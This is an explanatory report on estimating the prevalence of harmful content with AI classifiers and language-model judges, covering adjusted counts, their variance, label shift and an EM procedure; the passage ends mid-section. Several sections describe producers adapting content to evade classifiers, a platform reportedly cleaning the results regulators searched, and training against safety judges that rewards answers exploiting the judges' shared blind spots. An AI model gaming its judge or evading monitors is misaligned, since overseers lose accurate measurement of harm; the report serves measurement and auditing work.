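# Estimating prevalence with AI classifiers when the measured content can be optimized

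## What is a prevalence estimate, and why does it matter that the measured party can react?

A prevalence estimate is an estimate of how common something is in a defined population. Epidemiologists use the term for the share of people who have a disease at a given time. Online platforms, auditors and AI developers use it for measures of harm, such as the share of views that go to scam ads or the share of a chatbot's answers that contain dangerous advice. In this report, θ denotes the true share.

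Nobody can read everything on a large platform, so an analyst might estimate θ by drawing a random sample and paying people to label it, which is slow and expensive when harm is rare. The analyst could instead run an AI classifier over the whole population and count what it flags. This is cheap and fast, but the count can be wrong for two reasons. First, classifiers make errors, which distort the count in ways that statisticians understand well and can mostly correct. Second, the people, companies and models being measured can change what they produce or show once the classifier's results affect them, and the usual corrections assume that they don't.

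### The unit and the denominator

A figure such as "1% harmful" means little until someone says 1% of what. Facebook counts views, on the reasoning that content does harm by reaching people and that views are very unevenly spread: a post with a million views is a million times likelier to enter its sample than a post with one. YouTube's Violative View Rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* describes, also counts views. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give Pinterest's version as a formula. If item j has C_j views, and Y_j is 1 when the item breaks the policy and 0 when it doesn't, then

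θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

Setting every C_j to 1 turns this into the share of posts, which can be very different. For example, a platform might have 1,000 posts, of which ten are harmful and the rest get 100 views each. If moderators catch each harmful post after five views, prevalence is 1% by posts and 0.05% by views. If they miss one of the ten and it gets 11,000 views, prevalence is still 1% by posts but about 10% by views.

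Chatbot traffic has the same ambiguity, because prevalence can be measured over messages, conversations or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of the users active in a given week, a sevenfold difference for the same traffic.

Testers of AI models must also choose how to treat repeated attempts. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that count as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat that rate as an estimate whose meaning depends on the set of prompts, who or what judges success, and how the tester combines attempts. Suppose each harmful prompt gets through on 1% of independent tries. A tester who tries each prompt once will record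 a rate of about 1%, while one who tries each prompt 100 times and counts it as a success if any try works will record about 63%. For a similar reason, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, reports both the share of all its checks that a model fails and the share of queries on which the model fails at least one check.

A prevalence estimate also depends on the population measured, so anyone who can choose the population can change the estimate a lot without changing the classifier. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. OpenAI warns that it picks its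 test prompts for their difficulty, so error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

### From a score to a count

Here, a classifier is a program that scores how likely an item is to be harmful. When a language model grades another model's outputs, researchers usually call it a judge, but it does the same job. The classifier flags every item that scores above a threshold, which people choose based on what the flag is for. Meta, for example, banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, according to internal documents described in the Reuters stories collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A high threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans but misses more dishonest ones. It also reduces the number of flags, even though the ads are the same.

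A classifier's errors are measured against reference labels, which are treated as the truth and usually come from trained human reviewers. The classifier's sensitivity, s, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful items that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Precision changes when prevalence changes, even if s and f stay the same.

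The recurring example is a platform with 1,000,000 items, of which 1% are harmful. Its classifier has s = 0.80 and f = 0.02.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 8,000 | 19,800 | 27,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 970,200 | 972,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

An analyst who treats the flagged share as the prevalence, a method known as "classify and count", will report 2.78% when the true figure is 1%. The estimate is too high because the 2% error rate applies to 990,000 harmless items, while the 80% success rate applies to only 10,000 harmful ones.

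In general the expected flagged share is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and the same equation governs language-model judges, as both *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) point out. It has some unpleasant consequences. On a perfectly clean platform this classifier would still report 2%. If harm doubled from 1% to 2%, the reported figure would go from 2.78% to 3.56%, a rise of 28%. And 1% is a generous assumption for a large platform: the figures that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) highlights run from 0.07% to 0.21% of views. At a prevalence of 0.1% the example classifier would report 2.08%, more than twenty times the truth. Even a far better one struggles there. Dobi and colleagues work out that at 0.1% prevalence, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

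Collecting more data does not correct the bias that a classifier's errors introduce into a raw count. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that looks for solar panels in satellite images and correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of those without. In a town of 1,000 houses where 100 have panels, it counts 125. In a city ten times the size with the same share of panels, it counts 1,250 instead of 1,000. For any fixed pair of error rates, the raw count is right at exactly one prevalence, f / (1 − s + f), where s is the share of positives the classifier detects and f is the share of negatives it wrongly counts as positive. For the solar panel program, that prevalence is 60%.

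### Good at sorting, bad at counting

The classifier is still very useful for deciding what to review first. An item it flags has a 29% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.2% for an item it passes, so a moderation team will find harm about 140 times as often in the flagged pile as in the other. That difference is enough for sorting, but a count of flagged items is accurate only if false alarms and misses are equal in number, and here there are 19,800 false alarms and 2,000 misses.

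Conversely, a worse detector can produce the correct count. Suppose it finds only 5,000 of the 10,000 harmful items and wrongly flags 5,000 harmless ones. It still counts exactly 10,000. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) makes the same point with an imperfect classifier whose errors cancel. Machine-learning researchers therefore treat estimating class shares as a separate task, called quantification, with its own methods.

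A study of abuse aimed at chatbots shows how large the gap gets on real data. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran a list of hostile phrases and a moderation classifier over 1.5 million user messages from a public site for comparing models. A combination of the two flagged 3.0% of messages. After the researchers checked samples of the flagged messages and adjusted for precision, the estimate fell to 0.90%. In the identity hate category, only one of 76 flagged messages was a real case, a precision of 1.3%.

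That adjustment accounts only for false alarms. When Zeng and colleagues checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, they found four missed cases. The sample is far too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that 0.90% omits some cases. Checking flagged items cannot find these misses, because they are among the unflagged items. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot conversations, states that labels on flagged responses alone cannot yield recall or population prevalence.

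An analyst who knows s and f can solve the equation for θ. But s and f describe how the classifier performs on a particular body of content, so they can change when the content changes, even if the classifier stays the same.

### How content comes to be shaped against a classifier

Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975 in work on monetary policy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure too far doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms it.

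This happens most obviously because producers want their content to stay up. A scammer whose ad disappears will try other wording or another image, and will keep using whatever isn't removed. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), said of scammers who work around the company's measures that "the job of chasing them down never ends". The way classifiers are trained also puts defenders behind. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (2021), by Torabi, Arora and colleagues at Facebook, explains that daily labels are too few to train a classifier, so engineers pool labels from a trailing window and the classifier can miss emerging trends. The paper adds that a sharp rise in prevalence usually means that someone is exploiting a vulnerability.

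This can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a language model with a classifier's score as the reward, or generates many answers and keeps the one with the best score, the process also favours answers that score well for the wrong reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a less than perfect correlation between the proxy and the goal is enough, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another example, in which length correlates with quality but does not cause it, so selecting on a score that has picked up on length produces longer answers that are no better. The stakes are higher with safety scores. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of training with safety judges as the reward, reports that the judges share a blind spot. A second judge may well miss what the first one missed, and the paper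 takes the shared blind spot as a reason for audits that do not rely on the judges.

A company can also remove violations from the places an auditor will check. Japanese regulators were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of its ads, to see how well the company dealt with scams. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Meta replied that this was not misleading, since the ads were removed from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair answer about those ads, but after the deletions the search results no longer resembled the rest of Meta's ads, so a regulator couldn't use them to infer the share of scams among all ads.

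In the last route, the platform removes what the classifier catches. In the running example, suppose the platform deletes all 27,800 flagged items. Of the 972,200 that remain, 2,000 are harmful, or 0.21%. The same classifier would flag none of them, so classify and count would give an estimate of zero. Its sensitivity on the remaining items is also zero, since every harmful item left is one it missed. Torabi and colleagues face a less extreme case, in which the classifier handles the high-scoring items and the task is to estimate prevalence among the rest. They warn that even small systematic errors in the scores become large when extrapolated over billions of items.

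### What adaptation can corrupt

When the measured party reacts, the classifier's error rates are usually the first thing to change. Suppose that harm on the example platform doubles to 20,000 items, and that producers have learned enough to halve the classifier's sensitivity, from 0.80 to 0.40. The classifier now flags 8,000 harmful items and 19,600 harmless ones, so reported prevalence falls slightly, from 2.78% to 2.76%, even though harm has doubled. The false positive rate can change too. If ordinary users learn to avoid the words that trigger the classifier and f falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the original 10,000 harmful items produce a reported prevalence of 1.79%, an apparent drop of about a third with no change in harm.

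Human labels on a random sample avoid this problem because they need neither s nor f. But the estimate still depends on the sample being drawn fairly from what users actually see. A measured party that can predict which items an auditor will examine, or that supplies those items itself, can make that part of the population cleaner than the rest. The estimate can then be wrong even if every label is correct. For example, anyone who treated the scrubbed Ad Library searches as representative of the whole platform would get a wrong estimate.

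The reference labels can also fail, even when no one is trying to manipulate them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11% of views, up from 0.06–0.07% a quarter earlier, and attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows. If these changes can shift a published figure by about half, content built to look innocent to reviewers could plausibly shift it too. Models are also replacing the people who supply the labels. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to decide which flags were genuine, with one of the researchers rechecking 107 items, and Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. Content optimized against one model might then fool both the classifier and the reference labels meant to catch the classifier's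 mistakes.

Error rates, sample and reference labels call for different defences, and they organise what follows, in that order.

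## How do adjusted counts recover prevalence from an imperfect classifier?

An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can work back from the flagged share to the prevalence by solving p = sθ + f(1 − θ) for θ. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = f + θ(s − f), which leads to the adjusted count:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the running example, where the raw count was 2.78% and the truth was 1%, this works out as

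(0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01

If harm doubles and the flagged share rises to 3.56%, the same formula gives 2%.

The flagged share would be 2% on a platform with no harmful items and 80% on one with only harmful items, and it rises linearly with prevalence in between. The adjusted count measures how far the observed share lies along that range. Here it is 0.78 points above the minimum, out of a range of 78 points, so the estimated prevalence is 1%. Statisticians call the range, s − f, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items equally often. When J is 0, the flagged share is the same at every prevalence, so prevalence can't be recovered from it, and the formula divides by zero.

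### From screening tests to text classifiers

Epidemiologists developed this adjustment first. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment that epidemiologists now call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016) traces the general problem back to at least a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck.

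Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, derived the same equation at Hewlett-Packard Labs for jobs like counting the news articles about terrorism each month, and called it the adjusted count. Medical tests usually come with a validation study, but Forman had only the classifier's training data, so he estimated s and f by cross-validation. He split the data into 50 parts, trained on 49, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each part. He tried the method on 21 text classification tasks. With the true share fixed at 20%, adding positive training examples brought the adjusted count to 20%, while the raw count never settled at that value. With only ten positive examples, both were too low. His papers up to 2008 named the task quantification and added several variants of the method.

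### How precise is the answer?

The formula is exact when s and f are known exactly, which they rarely are. Analysts estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of items that have both a reference label and a classifier output. Suppose it contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless items, and the classifier has scored n items from the population. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance from the 1978 paper, which in the notation used here is

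Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J²

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the flagged share, in the false positive rate and in the sensitivity. With 2,000 harmless and 500 harmful calibration items, the running example gives:

| Source of uncertainty | Sample size | Term in brackets (× 10⁻⁸) | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged share, p | 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
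| False positive rate, f | 2,000 | 960 | 99.4% |
| Sensitivity, s | 500 | 3.2 | 0.3% |

Dividing the total by J² = 0.61 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.2% to 1.8%, which is very wide for a platform with a million classified items and 2,500 human labels.

Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in f. The classifier should wrongly flag about 40 of the 2,000 harmless calibration items, but chance moves that number by about six in either direction. If it flags 46, the analyst will estimate f as 2.3% and the prevalence as 0.6%, so six extra false positives lower the prevalence estimate by more than a third.

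Rare harms are hard to measure because the standard error is still 0.40 points when true prevalence is only 0.1%. That is four times the prevalence being estimated, and the interval runs from zero to about 0.9%. More labels narrow the interval only slowly. At 1% prevalence, narrowing it to plus or minus 0.2 points would take around 33,000 labeled harmless items instead of 2,000.

Finding enough harmful items to measure sensitivity is also difficult. A random sample would need about 50,000 items to contain 500 harmful ones, and labeling that many would let the analyst estimate prevalence directly, without a classifier, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. Harmful items can't be taken from the classifier's own flags, because the classifier flagged all of them and its measured sensitivity would be 100%. Calibration sets therefore tend to come from other sources, such as an earlier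 month or a pool enriched with harmful items, and the analyst has to assume that the error rates carry over.

Weak classifiers make the estimate much less precise because the variance has J² in its denominator. Halving J, with everything else the same, doubles the standard error, and offsetting that takes four times as many labels.

Leaving out the calibration terms makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. An analyst who treated s and f as known would report a standard error of 0.02 points and an interval of 0.96% to 1.04%. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, tested several intervals on about a million simulated data sets. The traditional ones, most of which treat the error rates as known, contained the true prevalence much less often than they should have.

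### Estimates below zero and above one

Edwards and colleagues adjust a prevalence estimate using very little calibration data. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The validation study for the test included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The adjusted estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if that one person had tested negative, and below zero if a second uninfected person had tested positive.

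The adjusted count is negative whenever p is below the estimated f, and above one whenever p is above the estimated s. The usual response, which Forman adopted, is to clip it to the range from 0 to 1. When the true prevalence is close to zero, unclipped estimates scatter on both sides of it, so setting the negative ones to zero makes their average too high. Averaging over months or regions before clipping reduces this bias.

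A negative estimate is also a useful warning. No prevalence can produce a flagged share below f, so unless the estimate is due to chance, the calibration rates are wrong for this population. In the earlier case, ordinary users learned to avoid the words that triggered the classifier, so f fell from 2% to 1% and the flagged share fell to 1.79%. An analyst still using the old rates would estimate prevalence at −0.27%. Clipping that estimate to zero would suggest that the platform had none of the measured content and would hide the sign that something had changed.

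When a corrected rate falls below zero, the cause is often too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrects the verdicts of a judge that decides whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, it had only three labelled out-of-catalogue items to estimate specificity from, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

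Bayesian methods avoid impossible values by starting with a probability distribution over prevalences between 0 and 1, doing the same for s and f, and updating all three on the data. Flor and colleagues found that this gave point estimates about as accurate as the adjusted count, if anything slightly better, and intervals that contained the true prevalence about as often as they should. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, extend this approach from flags to scores. They sort the scores into bins and jointly estimate the prevalence and how harmful and harmless items spread across the bins, so the final interval reflects uncertainty about the calibration set.

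### Choosing a threshold, or doing without one

Changing a classifier's threshold changes s and f, and therefore J. When positives are rare, a threshold chosen for accuracy may flag very little, which makes J small and the estimate unstable. Forman's variants allow many more false positives to get a larger J. According to *QuaPy* (2021), a software library for quantification, MAX uses the threshold where s − f is largest, X uses the one where s = 1 − f, and T50 uses the one where s is closest to 0.5. Median Sweep computes an adjusted count at every threshold and takes the median, and one version ignores thresholds where J is 0.25 or less. Kloos and colleagues report that Median Sweep did best on average among the count-correcting methods in a comparison of 24 estimators.

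For rare harms, the threshold that minimises the variance of the estimate is often a better choice than the one that maximises J, because almost all of the error comes from f. *Unified Framework for Quantification* credits this rule to a 2014 proposal by Friedman. If a stricter threshold cut the example classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 40% and its false positive rate from 2% to 0.2%, J would fall by half, but the standard error with the same calibration set would also fall, from 0.40 to 0.26 percentage points.

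The analyst can also skip the threshold and use the scores directly. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes this probabilistic adjusted count, which replaces s and f with the classifier's average scores on harmful and harmless items. If those averages are 0.65 and 0.05, and the average over the whole population is 0.056, the prevalence is (0.056 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 1%. In 2005, Forman rejected the simpler method of treating each score as a probability and reporting the average (5.6% here), because the probabilities depend on how common positives were in the data used to fit them and become wrong when the prevalence changes.

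### Language models as judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, first released in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen estimator to language-model judges. Its positive class is a correct answer, so its θ is accuracy. If "correct" stands for "harmless", the prevalence of harm is one minus its θ, its sensitivity is 1 − f, and its specificity is s. The estimate of harm is the same whichever class is called positive.

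The interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed in 2014 was the only non-Bayesian one that performed well in Flor's simulations. It adds two imaginary items to each calibration class, one flagged and one not, and about four to the main sample, half of them flagged. Without these items, a classifier that made no mistakes on a small calibration set would be treated as perfect. The analyst then recomputes the rates, puts them into the variance formula, shifts the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0 and 1. In the running example, the interval is 0.14% to 1.73%, close to the simpler one.

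Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Over 10,000 repetitions, their interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. An interval around the raw count almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the one accuracy at which the judge's errors cancel.

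They also derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget of labels between the classes. In terms of harm, the ratio of harmless to harmful calibration items should be about

m₀ / m₁ ≈ ((1 − p) / p) × √( f / (1 − s) )

Since the analyst doesn't know s and f in advance, the procedure starts with a small pilot, for example ten items of each class, and uses the pilot's error rates to divide the remaining labels between the classes. For the running example, the rule gives 11 harmless items for each harmful one. The rule assumes a nearly perfect judge, for which p and θ are close, but here p is almost three times θ. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 35 to one. The difference hardly matters, because with 2,500 labels both ratios give a standard error of 0.37 points, compared with 0.50 for an equal split.

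The same correction can produce very wide intervals when the judge is weak. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) estimated how often 17 language models endorse authoritarian statements. For open-ended answers to survey questions, it used three judge models and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. On 200 labelled answers, this panel had a sensitivity of 0.38 and a false positive rate of 0.03, so J was 0.35. With those rates, a flagged share of 21% becomes an estimate of 51%, and a flagged share of 38% becomes an estimate of 100%. The published estimate for EuroLLM is 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. The estimate depends heavily on sensitivity here because the behaviour is common. If the panel's true sensitivity were 0.25, the same 21% would imply a prevalence of 82%.

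Classifier errors can also distort comparisons between two groups. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found an 11.3-point difference between two conditions of an interactive test. Correcting each condition separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval that included zero. The paper concludes that the corrected result cannot support a headline claim, and that the method applies only when the calibration data are representative of the target and large enough.

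### When the correction makes things worse

The correction removes bias but adds variance, so it doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. In the running example, the raw count is 1.78 points too high, so a correction with a standard error of 0.40 points clearly improves the estimate. With only about 100 harmless calibration items, the correction's typical error would be as large as the bias it removes. With a weaker classifier that has a sensitivity of 30% and the same false positive rate, it would take about 1,500 harmless items to bring the typical error down to the size of the bias.

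The raw count is also more accurate than the adjusted count when its false positives and false negatives happen to cancel, which for the example classifier occurs at a prevalence of 9.1%. If the true prevalence is 9%, the raw count is off by 0.02 percentage points, while the adjusted count has a standard error of 0.42 points. Nobody can rely on this without already knowing roughly what the prevalence is.

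*SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many records in a database match a description. In that system, the ordinary and probabilistic adjusted counts were both clipped to zero for every query with a true rate below 1%, and both were too low between 1% and 5%. Averaging calibrated probabilities without further correction gave overestimates in this range, but its median errors were smaller, at 53% of the true rate below 1% and 34% between 1% and 5%, compared with 64% to 100% for the adjusted counts. Above 5%, the adjusted counts were within 8% of the truth in aggregate.

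A noisy correction can put models in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by how often people preferred their answers on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw count recovered the exact human ranking in 86% of random splits of the data, and the corrected estimate did so in only 46%. When they raised the share of data used for calibration from 10% to 40%, the corrected estimate recovered the ranking in 75% of splits and the raw count in 61%. With a worse judge, Gemini-3-Flash, the corrected estimate recovered it in 37% of splits and the raw count in none. The correction could reorder the models because each model had its own estimated error rates. Applying one pair of rates to all six would have kept the raw order, but that is justified only if the judge has the same error rates on every model's answers.

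Sometimes it is better to ignore the classifier and count human labels. In the running example, 2,500 labels on a plain random sample would have a standard error of 0.20 points, half that of the adjusted count. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction does better than human labels alone, assuming a large random calibration set and unlimited classified items. With a judge that is right 95% of the time on both classes, it does better only if the prevalence is between about 6% and 94%. At 99% accuracy, the range is about 1% to 99%. None of the seven judges they assessed for Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to do better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the labels are a random sample of the population being measured, prediction-powered inference (covered later) has a smaller variance than the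 adjusted count in large samples.

The adjusted count is most useful when the analyst can calibrate once and apply the result many times as prevalence changes. Whether this is possible depends on which of the classifier's properties stay constant.

### The precision shortcut, and what has to stay constant

Many teams know their classifier's precision and recall but not its false positive rate. They can use

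θ = p × precision / recall

Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives the share of all items that are both flagged and harmful. The classifier catches only a fraction s of the harmful items (its recall), so dividing by s gives the prevalence of harmful items. In the running example, 2.78% × 0.288 / 0.80 = 1%.

The shortcut works very well if the precision estimate is current. Suppose the analyst labels 2,000 randomly chosen flagged items instead of 2,000 harmless ones, and keeps the 500 harmful items for estimating recall. The standard error drops from 0.40 to 0.04 percentage points because the false positive rate no longer enters the calculation.

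The shortcut goes wrong with an old precision figure as soon as prevalence changes. If harm doubles to 2%, precision rises from 29% to 45% because there are more harmful items to find. If the shortcut still uses 29%, it converts the new flagged share of 3.56% into an estimate of 1.28%. If harm disappears, the flagged share is 2% and the shortcut gives 0.72% instead of zero. With precision and recall both fixed, the shortcut multiplies the raw count by a constant, here 0.36, so it understates every change just as the raw count does. The adjusted count correctly gives 2% and zero, because s and f describe each class separately and needn't change when the mix does.

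The error rates used in the correction must be measured in the same unit as the prevalence estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that monitors AI agents handling customers' transactions. The flagged share counts conversational turns, but the judge's recall is known only for defect patterns, so the paper presents its corrected figures as an order-of-magnitude illustration. Likewise, a platform that reports prevalence by views needs the share of harmful views that fall on flagged posts. This can be far below the share of harmful posts flagged if the classifier misses one post that goes viral.

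The larger assumption is that s and f are the same in the calibration set and in the population. Lee and colleagues justify it by pointing out that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both. But a judge can make more mistakes on some texts than on others, and they list response length, style and type of prompt among the factors that could break the assumption. Forman's 2005 paper considers changes in how many positives there are and explicitly excludes changes in what they look like.

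Adaptation changes what harmful content looks like. In the earlier example, harm doubled to 2% while producers halved the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, and the flagged share fell slightly to 2.76%. The adjusted count still uses a sensitivity of 80%, so it gives a prevalence of 0.97% instead of 2%.

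## What does label shift assume, and how do its estimators work?

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, with no change in the distribution of content within each class. Let x be everything about an item that a classifier can use, such as its text or image, and let y be its reference label, harmful or harmless. Under label shift, P(y) differs between the calibration set and the target population, but P(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which brings in more patients with the disease, but their chest X-rays look like those of earlier pneumonia patients.

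This assumption lets an analyst reuse old values of s and f. A classifier's output depends only on x, so if harmful items look the way they did before, the classifier will flag the same share of them. The same is true of harmless items. Precision still changes with prevalence.

### Label, covariate and concept shift

If a scam ring doubles its budget and buys twice as many of the same ads, the result is label shift, because there are more scams but they look like the old ones.

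Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, an election fills a platform with political comments, which readers find toxic more often than comments about gardening. Any given comment is as likely to be toxic as it was before, but the mix has changed. A larger share of toxic comments is now about politics, so values of s and f from a quieter month may be wrong.

Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, a platform might ban ads for weight-loss drugs that it used to allow. The ads are the same and the classifier flags as many as before, so its output doesn't show that prevalence has risen. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) knew of no quantification method designed for this case and argued that any solution would need new information, such as fresh labels.

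One way to choose between label shift and covariate shift is to ask whether the label causes the content or the content causes the label. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, point out that a disease causes its symptoms, which suits label shift, while the words of a comment cause readers to find it toxic, which suits covariate shift. By this reasoning, label shift suits fraudulent ads better than it suits toxic comments, because an advertiser usually intends to defraud people before writing the ad.

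### Inverting the confusion matrix

The adjusted count handles two classes. With more classes, the analyst needs a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each output for each true class. Suppose a calibration set gives these rates:

| Classifier's output | Harmless items | Scams | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 96% | 20% | 30% |
| Scam | 3% | 70% | 10% |
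| Hate speech | 1% | 10% | 60% |

If the population is 90% harmless, 6% scams and 4% hate speech, the classifier will label 7.3% of items as scams, because

0.03 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.073

By the same arithmetic, it labels 3.9% as hate speech and 88.8% as harmless. The analyst observes these three outputs and knows the matrix, so only the three true shares are unknown. Each row of the matrix gives one equation, and solving the three equations gives true shares of 90%, 6% and 4%.

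Now suppose scams double to 12% of items, replacing harmless ones. The amount of hate speech stays the same, but its raw count rises from 3.9% to 4.4% because the classifier mistakes a tenth of scams for hate speech. Solving the equations again gives 4%.

In matrix form, if q is the list of output shares, C the confusion matrix and θ the list of true shares, then q = Cθ and θ = C⁻¹q. With two classes, this reduces to the adjusted count. The determinant of the two-class matrix is s − f, which is Youden's J, so the matrix has an inverse whenever J isn't zero.

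Lipton and colleagues call their version black box shift estimation. It solves for the ratio of each class's new share to its old share, then multiplies by the old shares, which gives the same answer. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes it as a rediscovery of the adjusted count. Lipton and colleagues add a theory of when the method works. It requires label shift, an invertible matrix, and calibration examples of every class in the target population, so it fails if a new category of harm appears. It can work even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. The bound on the squared error shrinks as the samples grow, and it increases with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which is roughly the counterpart of J in the two-class case.

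The paper also gives a test for label shift. If P(x | y) is stable, the distribution of the classifier's outputs changes exactly when the class shares change, so an analyst can test for a change by comparing old and new outputs, without new labels. The test is unreliable if P(x | y) changes. In the earlier example, harm doubled and producers halved the classifier's sensitivity, so the flagged share barely moved, from 2.78% to 2.76%, and the test would probably miss the increase in harm.

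### Correcting the scores one round at a time

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed another method that uses scores instead of flags. They wanted to update a classifier's probabilities after a change in class shares, and the prevalence estimate was a by-product. The method starts with a guess at the new prevalence and corrects every score as if that guess were correct. It then averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate of prevalence, and repeats the process with that estimate.

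Let r be an item's original score, π the prevalence in the training data and θ the current estimate. In the notation used here, the update that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives is

corrected score = (rθ/π) / [ rθ/π + (1 − r)(1 − θ)/(1 − π) ]

and the new θ is the average of the corrected scores. Here are two rounds for five items, with a classifier whose training data were half harmful, so π = 0.5:

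| Item | Original score | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average (new θ) | | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Round 1 starts with θ = π, which leaves the scores unchanged, and their average is 0.38. Round 2 sets θ to 0.38. For item A, the harmful term is 0.90 × 0.38/0.5 = 0.684 and the harmless term is 0.10 × 0.62/0.5 = 0.124, so the corrected score is 0.684/0.808 = 0.85. The average corrected score across all items is 0.31, which becomes θ in round 3. Each round starts from the original scores and changes only θ. Round 3 gives 0.27, and the estimate settles at about 0.22.

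*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that this procedure is a case of expectation maximization (EM), a standard way to find the most likely value of a parameter when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels, and 0.22 is the prevalence that makes the five items most likely.

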